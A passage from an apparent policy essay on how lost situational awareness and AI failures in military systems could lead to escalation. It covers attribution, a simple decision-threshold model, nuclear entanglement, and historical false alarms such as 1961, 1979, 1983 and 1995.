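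In every run, the players focused in the first half on who was responsible, and in particular on whether China was involved. They wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's close cooperation within days to lock down networks, which they would be very unlikely to get while mobilising against it.

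So they looked for "no-regret options", steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included hardening military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. Such steps would work just as well for the headquarters with the grey screen, though a rival that saw American forces tighten their communications might not see this as harmless.

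Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, which works against the calming effect in the surveys. Doubt about who is guilty may hold leaders back, but a blackout in a crisis also leaves them unsure what is coming next, which pushes them to act more aggressively.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution matters to the choice of response, because the same problem arose in all four runs. It is weaker evidence of how often leaders would blame the wrong country, because the organisers gave the players no real clues to the culprit in the first half, notetakers recorded discussions rather than binding decisions, and two thirds of the players were analysts. The attack also disrupted civilian infrastructure more than the military's situational awareness.

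### Third parties

Someone outside a crisis might blind one side in the hope that it would blame the other. Cold War strategists called a nuclear war that began this way "catalytic", and many thought the idea unworkable. Johnson, in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology is making it more plausible. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes an incident that started with just a false news story. In 2016 a website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry denied the report and nothing more happened.

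States already disguise their attacks as another country's. American authorities say that the GRU attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses, and Russian hackers have used Iranian tools in the Middle East. Baliga and two colleagues argue that if one country attacks often, investigators suspect it first, which makes attacking safer for everyone else. Their model predicts that aggressive countries, and those whose attacks are easy to trace, are the most likely to be imitated. Alexander Wolitzky, one of the three, told MIT News that if the United States' first instinct were always to retaliate against Russia and China, it would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

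Evidence also becomes weaker when attackers copy each other's tools. Suppose two countries seem equally likely to be responsible for an attack, and investigators find a tool that the first country uses in 80% of its attacks and the second in 2%. The probability that the first country is responsible is then about 98%. If the second country copies the tool and uses it in 40% of its attacks, the probability falls to about 67%.

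Political context often helps identify who was responsible. Few governments had both the means and a reason to cut off Ukrainian communications an hour before Russia invaded, so the main suspect was clear without forensic evidence. Context is a less reliable guide when a third party or coincidence has produced it.

In February 1998, while the United States was sending 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders broke into at least 11 Pentagon systems. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways to Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The timing, route and targets were all consistent with an Iraqi attack. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by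 Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Baliga and colleagues write that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel, who weren't trying to start a war, though the crisis made it look as if they were.

A third party would still find it hard to provoke a war between two other countries deliberately. It would have to break into a well-defended system, leave evidence that misleads professional investigators, and count on the victim to strike before anyone discovers the deception. The known false-flag operations look like attempts to avoid blame, not to start such a war. The danger is greatest when a crisis is already close to war, because the victim may not wait for an investigation.

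### Could AI speed up attribution?

The players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to analyse AI-enabled attacks rapidly, trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from an intentional attack. Parts of this seem quite feasible. AI can read millions of log entries in the time a person takes to read a page, compare malicious code with every known sample, and rerun a failed model on the same data until the fault reappears. Investigators could then tell a fault from an attack in minutes instead of days.

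A model analysing an incident can only use the logs it has. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments depended on whatever the AI's developer chose to share, based on three RAND Europe exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. The officials also spent time debating what they were facing because they had not agreed beforehand when an incident became a national crisis, and faster analysis wouldn't have settled that. Contracts that oblige suppliers to hand over logs within the hour might help a headquarters that has lost situational awareness more than a better model would.

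AI is less likely to help identify who was responsible, because attackers can also use it to imitate another country's code and habits. It can do little to establish intent, which is often not recorded in any log. An AI system used to investigate a failure may also repeat the error it is meant to find if it relies on the same data feeds as the system that failed.

Baliga and colleagues also warn that better attribution can weaken deterrence. A government that expects near-certain proof may stop responding to good evidence that falls short of it, so attackers who leave only that kind of evidence run less risk. Detecting more attacks without identifying the attackers can also backfire. In their model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, or to miss an attack entirely rather than blame the wrong party for it. An AI investigator should therefore be able to answer "unknown", and the admiral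 should have a plan for the rest of the night that works with that answer.

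## How a lost picture can lead to escalation

If the staff can only answer "unknown", the admiral's government still has to choose whether to wait for more information or act as if an attack has begun, for example by striking the missile batteries along the coast. How sure leaders should be before they strike depends on how harmful it would be to wait during a real attack, and how harmful it would be to strike when a bad update had broken the map.

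### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, and measure losses in arbitrary units. Waiting costs L if the attack is real and nothing if it is not. Acting costs A if the attack is real, since the enemy still does some damage. It costs W if there is no attack, because the government has then started a fight over a software fault. On average:

loss from waiting = p × L

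loss from acting = p × A + (1 − p) × W

Acting looks better when it has the lower average loss, which is when

p > W / (W + L − A).

L − A is the damage that a strike prevents if the attack is real. The more damage it would prevent, the less certain leaders need to be before they order it.

| Situation | W | L | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map works | 80 | 100 | 60 | 67% |
| The map is dark, so waiting is more dangerous | 80 | 200 | 60 | 36% |
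| The map is dark, and a strike would also work less well | 80 | 200 | 150 | 62% |

Losing situational awareness raises L because ships that cannot see missiles coming cannot dodge them or shoot them down. It can also raise A, because a strike based on old positions may hit empty ground while the launchers fire from somewhere else. If such a strike would prevent no losses, A equals L, the threshold is 100%, and leaders have no reason to strike on suspicion.

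The same blackout can therefore lead a state either to strike quickly or to hold back. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 50%, as in the earlier example of a blackout in a crisis with heavily used equipment. They would wait in the first and last rows of the table and strike in the middle one. The middle row describes a state that can no longer see threats to its own forces but can still hit its enemy's, for instance because its targets are fixed airfields and radars. A state that must find mobile launchers before it can hit them is closer to the last row.

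Real leaders do not know these numbers, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting ten minutes and checking again. Including that option would usually favour patience. The formula also depends on leaders judging W correctly. If they assume a mistaken strike would end with an apology and set W at 40 instead of 80, the threshold with a working map falls from 67% to 50%.

### Five routes to escalation

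The best-known route to escalation is for a state to strike early because it fears losing the forces it would strike with. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, describes how a smaller nuclear power under close surveillance may feel that it must "use or lose" its weapons. HCSS's *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), a Dutch report, treats the disruption of command and control as one of three ways new technology affects nuclear stability. Some governments openly keep the option of striking first. In August, PressTV's *Iran could take ‘pre-emptive’ action under new ‘offensive’ doctrine* (2026) reported an army spokesman's announcement of the new doctrine, six months after a surprise attack killed Iran's supreme leader. Such announcements are partly meant to deter, so they are weak evidence of what Iran would do if it lost situational awareness.

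Leaders may also assume the worst, which amounts to setting p at 100%. This is sensible for precautions that do little harm if no attack is coming, such as waking the crews, but very harmful when deciding whether to strike. In the middle row of the table, if the true chance of an attack is 9%, striking leads to an average loss of 78 (0.09 × 60 + 0.91 × 80), while waiting leads to an average loss of 18 (0.09 × 200).

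A headquarters that expects to lose contact may authorise local commanders to act on their own. An enemy then gains less by destroying the headquarters, so its leaders have less reason to strike early. But more people can then start a war, and each of them sees a smaller part of the situation. If each commander has a 1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is nearly 10%, assuming they decide independently.

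Leaders can also lose the ability to restrain or recall units they meant to keep under control. If a ship has orders to attack at dawn unless headquarters cancels, and the communications link fails, headquarters can no longer stop the attack. Iran may have had this problem in the first days of the 2026 war, after American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, to whom the Revolutionary Guard reported. When Iranian forces hit a port in Oman, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that this "was not our choice", and that military units were isolated and following general instructions they had received in advance, according to NDTV's *Oman Not Our Choice*. Any loss of control resulted from the death of leaders rather than a failure of AI. The Associated Press noted that the explanation could also be an excuse to calm Iran's neighbours. Oman had no quick way to check, so it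 might not have believed the explanation even if it was true.

Alert measures are a less safe middle course than they appear, because the rival may respond with countermeasures. Suppose an alert does 5 units of harm if it proves unnecessary and reduces the loss in a real attack from 100 to 80. Ordering it is then worthwhile if the probability of attack is above 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, so leaders would act on a fairly weak suspicion. If the rival's countermeasures raise the harm from an unnecessary alert to 20, the threshold rises to 50%. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives a nuclear example. A Russian government worried about its missiles might disperse the mobile ones and put bombers on alert, and Washington might conclude that Moscow was planning to use nuclear weapons first.

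### One night from both sides

Suppose a bad update really did cause the blackout in the strait. The admiral and the government on the coast might experience the next 40 minutes like this:

| Time | At the admiral's headquarters | On the coast |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The map goes dark, and staff switch to backup radios | The fleet's usual radio traffic stops, and unfamiliar encrypted traffic begins |
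| 02:20 | The admiral spreads the ships out in case missiles are coming, and each turns on its own radar | Warships leave their patrol line and sweep the coast with radar |
| 02:35 | A patrol aircraft flies towards the coast to see whether the batteries are preparing to fire | An aircraft that could be marking targets approaches |
| 02:50 | The aircraft reports launchers leaving their sheds, and then its data link fails | The government moves its launchers out of danger and jams the strait to hide them |

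Neither government wants a war, and each step is a reasonable precaution, but by 02:50 both have what looks like evidence of an attack. Hersman and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's term for this, "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which can cause a war that neither side wants.

When the admiral interprets the launchers' movement, it is easy to forget that the coastal government has just watched a fleet scatter and an aircraft approach. Suppose the estimated chance of an attack was 50% before the launchers moved, and that launchers would leave their sheds before 90% of real attacks. On an ordinary night, a government with no plan to attack might move them 10% of the time. The movement would then be nine times as likely if an attack were coming, and the estimate would rise to 90%, above every threshold in the first table. But a government frightened by the fleet and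 the aircraft might move them 60% of the time even with no plan to attack. The movement would then be only one and a half times as likely if an attack were coming, and the estimate would rise to 60%, which is above the lowest threshold of 36% but below the other two.

To interpret the other side's reaction correctly, the staff have to remember how their own precautions looked from the coast. Jervis argues that leaders tend to blame a rival's motives instead of its situation, which suggests that the staff will often forget this. The admiral's government could telephone to explain that its screens had failed, but that would tell a possible attacker that the fleet was blind.

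AI can count the launchers that leave their sheds much faster than a person can, but it is less useful for working out why they left. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries such as an opponent's intentions or resolve. Software can use physics to predict where a missile will land, but to predict whether a government will fire, it has to infer what leaders are thinking from what they do. A wrong prediction about a government may look as precise on the screen as a missile's predicted landing point.

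Differences in how states organise command add to the confusion. RAND's 2026 study found that democracies often favour distributed authority, while more centralised states may prefer tightly controlled, automated decision-making, and that each may misread the other as a result. A government that closely controls its own captains could mistake one foreign captain's nervous manoeuvre for national policy. Zatsepina (2026), using Russia as an example, similarly argues that AI could increase the risk of nuclear powers misperceiving each other if they understand deterrence differently.

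### Entanglement

Losing a conventional operating picture is more dangerous when the equipment that provides it also serves nuclear forces. When conventional and nuclear forces share sensors and communication links, an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done the most to develop this idea, known as entanglement.

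The United States could mistake an attack on its early-warning satellites for preparation for nuclear war. Until the mid-1980s, it used them only to detect nuclear missiles, but they now also warn of conventional launches, which gives regional missile defences time to prepare. In a war in Europe, Russia might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through those defences. "But from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

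Acton and two colleagues call this a misinterpreted warning. They also describe a slower danger, in which Washington might not expect an immediate nuclear attack but might still fear for its plans to limit the damage if the war turned nuclear later. Those plans would involve finding and destroying mobile missiles, which takes very capable sensors and links. If these were failing, leaders might think they had to act now or lose the chance.

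Russia and China worry about being disarmed. American forces might strike a Russian radar because it tracks satellites, and Moscow could mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. If Russia lost its early-warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its ground radars then failed or detected an attack.

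*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more command systems, nuclear forces rely more on shared equipment, the United States cut backups after the Cold War to save money, and war plans increasingly include attacks on an enemy's command systems.

The main reply is *Unraveling Entanglement*, in which RAND researchers Snyder and Blanc argue that these concerns are overstated and the risks manageable. They found that the United States never fully separated its nuclear and conventional command systems during the Cold War, and no evidence that fear of inadvertent escalation shaped its decisions about them. Complete separation would not solve the problem anyway, because radar generally cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and no state could prove to a rival that a "nuclear-only"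 system had no other use. They recommend having many different systems, so that the loss of any one matters less.

Snyder and Blanc accept part of Acton's case, however. Conventional weapons can now threaten systems that they could not reach during the Cold War. Having many backups also gives an enemy less reason to spare any one system, because the enemy expects its loss to do little harm. Snyder and Blanc also warn that the president and advisers may escalate too early, for fear of losing more, if command systems fail in a pattern they did not expect. They therefore want the military to work out in advance how its systems would degrade under attack, and to tell leaders what to expect. That would be harder for AI systems, whose failures are difficult to predict.

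Recent fighting gives some support to the sceptics. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons, but Russia has not used any in response. An attack on entangled systems therefore need not lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. Washington would find it harder to dismiss a Russian or Chinese attack on American warning satellites.

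### Three scenarios of AI failure

AI failures can lead to each of the main kinds of escalation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three scenarios.

In the scenario for accidental escalation, an offensive operation that uses AI or interferes with an enemy's AI causes failures that nobody foresaw. For instance, the admiral's navy might try to hide its ships by tampering with the software that sorts the coast's radar tracks. If the software then began to label airliners as missiles, an automatic battery might shoot one down.

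CSET illustrates inadvertent escalation with an AI system that gives decision-makers bad information because it is insecure, badly trained or wrong for the task. The false report about the Chinese ship comes close to this, although officials caught it before anyone boarded.

Deliberate escalation can begin when a military discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. The discovery normally helps, because the staff learn that their picture is false, but they may not know how long it has been false or what else the intruder has reached. They could then lose confidence in all their systems at once, including those that are working perfectly. If war seems near, leaders may doubt that their most important forces still work or would survive, and decide to strike while they can.

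CSET sees a dilemma behind all three scenarios. Decision-makers want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it makes them uncertain about when it will fail and what will happen if it does. CSET does not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

There is little evidence that AI is already central to nuclear command. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes its role there as support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) is more worried about the systems around nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. An AI error in a conventional intelligence report could therefore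 reach a president who does not know that AI contributed to the report.

SIPRI's analysis of decision-support systems similarly concludes that, although a person still makes the decision, the software weakens the conditions for good judgement by hiding context, encouraging automation bias and speeding up the process. A later SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), adds that states automate faster because they fear missing a real attack as well as seeing a false one.

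The RAND study of non-nuclear command and control describes current trends as potentially destabilising because of dependence on companies, opaque automation and pressure to decide faster. It also finds that attacks on command systems may be better at disrupting an opponent than at controlling one, especially if the opponent's forces need constant coordination between land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. An attacker who blinds such a force may therefore have little influence over what it does next. This is a judgement about the direction of the risk and does not measure its size.

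### Do secure nuclear forces remove the need for haste?

A government whose nuclear forces would survive any attack, such as one with submarines hidden at sea, can wait out the blackout, find out what happened and retaliate a week later. It would gain little by striking first, so it needs near-certainty before doing so. This is a strong objection to the idea that losing situational awareness leads to nuclear war, and SIPRI largely accepts it for the biggest powers. Finding and destroying submarines, silos and several airbases at once would still take an enormous effort, even with AI, so SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term.

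The objection is weaker for states with small arsenals. SIPRI gives India, Pakistan and North Korea as examples. Hersman and colleagues argue that two powers with secure forces are safer when they can see each other's weapons. But when one of them is much weaker, the same knowledge gives both a reason to strike first, the stronger to disarm its rival and the weaker to avoid being disarmed.

Distance also matters, because a missile fired from nearby leaves little time to assess it. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani targets, including an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead, Su and colleagues report. SIPRI concluded that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked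 turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis", according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons despite this pressure, but 45 seconds is too short to investigate a failed sensor.

Even the United States and Russia, which have the most secure nuclear forces, keep some of them ready to launch quickly. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) gives SIPRI's estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Both countries can launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. This option matters most for missiles in silos, because the enemy knows where they are. A president could accept the loss of the silos and rely on submarines, but the option to launch on warning creates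 a deadline for deciding.

China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to find a mistake before launching. That time may be shrinking. A retired Chinese missile officer has claimed that China can react within minutes, and India has begun to put missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep the warheads attached.

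Forces that survive an attack still need to receive orders. In 2018, Acton and colleagues thought that Washington was unlikely to fear being disarmed, but that this could change if its links to its nuclear forces became vulnerable. Even if a submarine is safe from attack, a government that cannot contact it may not be sure it can still use it.

Secure nuclear forces protect conventional weapons least. Ships, airfields and satellites can all be lost in the first minutes of a war, and most states have no nuclear forces to fall back on. Even if a destroyer's country has a submarine hidden in the Atlantic that could answer a nuclear attack, the submarine can't stop a missile fired at the destroyer from the coast, so the destroyer's captain still has a reason to fire first.

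## What past false alarms and unclear incidents show

Commanders lost track of events, or trusted a false picture of them, many times before anyone used modern AI, and some of those commanders had nuclear weapons available. None of the nuclear cases led to war, but they are still the best real evidence about the later links of the chain, when people must interpret a failure and decide how to respond. Officers with a few minutes to interpret an alarm probably behave much as they did then, even though their computers are very different.

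### The blackout of November 1961

At about five in the morning on 24 November 1961, a signal board at the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) indicated trouble at the radar stations that scanned the Arctic for Soviet missiles. SAC controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Its officers tried to reach the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too.

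*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the Washington Star article that revealed the incident, describes how they reasoned. It would make sense for an attacker to destroy the radars first, and missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. The other possible explanation was a fault, but duplicate circuits were supposed to prevent all the links from failing together. The Berlin crisis was at its peak, but intelligence had detected no Soviet preparations for a strike. Analysts also thought the Soviet Union had too few missiles and bombers to do more than damage the United States, and that attacking would lead to its own destruction.

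General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all bombers on alert, which already had hydrogen bombs aboard, to taxi to their runways and wait. The links came back after just over four minutes. Power let the bombers keep rolling to be safe, and sent them back to routine alert once they were all in position, 12½ minutes after the first order.

The duplicate lines had all run through one point. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, says this was a relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated. Phillips was a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, but the list relies mainly on archival research by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* blames a telephone company's switch, and other accounts blame a technician's mistake. Phillips and the Stiftung both say the crew of a B-52 bomber radioed one of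 the radar stations and learned that nothing had happened. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber, so it is unclear whether the crew's call or the return of the lines ended the alarm.

Some details in the retellings are wrong or doubtful. In both later accounts, SAC loses contact with three radar stations, but the third, in England, did not open until September 1963, according to Ray's official history of the radar network, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Phillips also repeats the recollection of a former technician at one bomber base that the first order received there was to fly straight to the targets. Nothing in Fryklund's account supports this.

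Ray's history helps to explain why nobody had noticed the weak point. The station at Thule, in Greenland, had two separate routes to Colorado Springs, an undersea cable and a radio link. Engineers had duplicated the difficult stretch across the Arctic, but the lines converged for the easier final stretch from Colorado Springs to Omaha.

### Two false attacks on American screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed the live display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the simulation looked like the all-out attack operators had always feared, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The false attack also appeared at several command posts at once, which made a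 local glitch seem unlikely.

Ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. A diplomatic account cited by Eurasia Review says the check took less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight.

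The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. But after months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, now held by the National Security Archive, that the staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The false alarm also did some diplomatic damage. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A State Department adviser called the language of the American reply gratuitously insulting.

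Seven months later, a 46-cent computer chip caused another alarm. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens looked normal because they didn't show what it was sending.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon after, the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

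A Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), found that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not fit any pattern expected of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Convening it automatically set off further precautions, and the Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

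One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. about an all-out attack with 2,200 missiles, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because Phillips puts the 1979 alarm at 8:50 a.m., and the chip fault behind the 1980 alarm, which turned zeros into twos, would produce a number like 2,200.

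### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that he had doubted the warning because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He could not be certain until about 20 minutes had passed and nothing had landed. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

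Petrov's job was to report, and generals and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it states that only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. Soviet leaders would have been receptive to a warning of attack, however. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the American intelligence review that the article describes concluded that Soviet leaders thought the United States might be seeking the ability to strike first.

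### Real events that people misread or could not explain

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American U-2 spy planes had orders to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace. On the night of the 26th, one took off from Alaska for the North Pole, where its pilot had to navigate by the stars. The northern lights made the star readings inaccurate, and the next day the plane strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down, and American fighters went up to protect it. Phillips notes that the American fighters carried nuclear missiles that each pilot could have fired without further permission. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber.

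On the same day, American destroyers in the Atlantic found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the crew apparently never received it. They had lost contact with Moscow, the air was foul and very hot, and they had a nuclear torpedo aboard that the Americans did not know about. Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, recalled about 40 years later that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, then helped calm the captain. In Arkhipov's account, the worst moment came after they had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew over firing its guns and dropping flares. Other veterans doubt that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo. The destroyers held their fire, and the submarine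 later slipped away.

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within about ten minutes, radar had shown that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Some Russian specialists think that Yeltsin exaggerated the danger.

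American officers had faced a similar problem 15 years earlier, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to a memo by Brzezinski's military assistant, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

On 23 October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force responded calmly, sending security teams to check the silos, and traced the failure to a badly seated circuit card. There was no crisis at the time, and similar failures had occurred at two other bases 12 years earlier, so officers had good reason to suspect their own equipment.

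On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan tracked it over its territory for 124 kilometres, or less than four minutes, until it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested the next day. India admitted the launch on 11 March and blamed it on a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August, it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

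| Incident | What people saw | What they believed | How long they were unsure | What they did | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC blackout, 1961 | Dead lines to radars and air defence headquarters | Either an attack or an "impossible" fault | Just over 4 minutes | Moved bombers to runways | Lines returned; a bomber reportedly reached Thule by radio |
| Stray U-2, 1962 | An American plane over Siberia | Perhaps a spy plane, perhaps a bomber | Roughly an hour | Both sides sent up fighters | The plane left |
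| B-59, 1962 | Explosions round the submarine, no word from Moscow | Some aboard thought war might have begun | Hours | Reportedly readied a nuclear torpedo, then surfaced | The destroyers did not attack |
| NORAD, 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Possibly an all-out attack | 6 to 8 minutes | Launched fighters and the airborne command post | Sensors had detected nothing |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A possible attack, then an error | Minutes | Started bomber engines | No sensor data, displays that disagreed |
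| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Five missile launches | Petrov suspected a false alarm | About 20 minutes | Reported a false alarm | No radar confirmation, no impact |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | One rocket like a submarine's missile | A possible attack | About 10 minutes | Alerted the president | The rocket's path |
| 50 US missiles, 2010 | Missiles that stopped reporting | Probably a fault | About 45 minutes without contact | Checked the silos | Contact returned; technicians found the fault |
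| BrahMos, 2022 | A missile from India | Unclear whether India had meant it | Minutes in flight, two days until India explained | Protested | No second missile, India's admission |

### Why none of them escalated

Checks against an independent second source did most to expose past false alarms. The American warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engines and radars to track the missile itself, and a fault in one rarely produces matching false data in the other. In October 1979, a single West Coast radar generated a high-confidence warning that a missile would land off Oregon, but the object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) explains in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the lack of confirmation from a second radar helped persuade the Pentagon's duty officer not to wake the defence secretary.

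Sometimes the second source comes from outside the military. When a burst from the sun degraded the Arctic warning radars in May 1967, solar observers had already reported a large flare, according to CBS News. Without their reports, officers could have mistaken the interference for Soviet jamming.

AI could make this kind of cross-checking faster and more thorough. A computer can detect in a fraction of a second that no sensor data lie behind a warning, and after the 1980 alarms NORAD added software that checked each outgoing message for errors. But fusing the feeds can also hide discrepancies that would reveal an error. In 1980, SAC received data directly from some of the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and the two did not match. If every feed passes through the same platform, officers lose that comparison, and the platform can introduce errors between them and the sensors,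 as the relay station in Colorado did.

Whether officers catch an error also depends on how plausible it looks. Officers in 1980 became suspicious partly because the numbers made no sense, whereas the false attack of 1979 was convincing because people had designed it to resemble a real one. A language model's mistakes are likely to be more like the 1979 error, since the model produces text that plausibly comes next. A quick check for internal consistency would miss them.

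Time to check an alarm also helped, often because the first precaution could be reversed. Power's bombers could wait on the runway, and even in the air they would have turned back without a second order. Fryklund reports that SAC and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending that order. Missiles cannot turn back after launch, and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that American plans from the late 1970s to launch while under attack weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. AI that detects a launch sooner could restore some of the time for checking, unless leaders use it to respond sooner.

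Reversible precautions can still alarm the other side. After the 1980 false alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers starting their engines and react. A defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Low political tension made it easier to suspect a fault in 1995 and 2010. It can't be the whole explanation, because the incidents of 1961, 1962 and 1983 all happened at times of high tension. But it may explain much of Pakistan's restraint in 2022, since a lone unarmed missile in a quiet week was unlikely to be the start of a war. In May 2025, when India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, the same accident would have looked like another attack. AI has no obvious way to lower tension, and software that considered the political situation when scoring a warning would probably have rated Petrov's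 1983 alarm as more likely to be real.

The most famous explanation for why these incidents did not escalate is individual judgement. Petrov and Arkhipov are celebrated for theirs, and Odom's memo suggests a less famous example. In October 1979, the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a conference that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered it but decided not to. Software following the rule would have started the conference, which might have done no harm, but frightened people at the top of government would have been responding to a piece of space junk.

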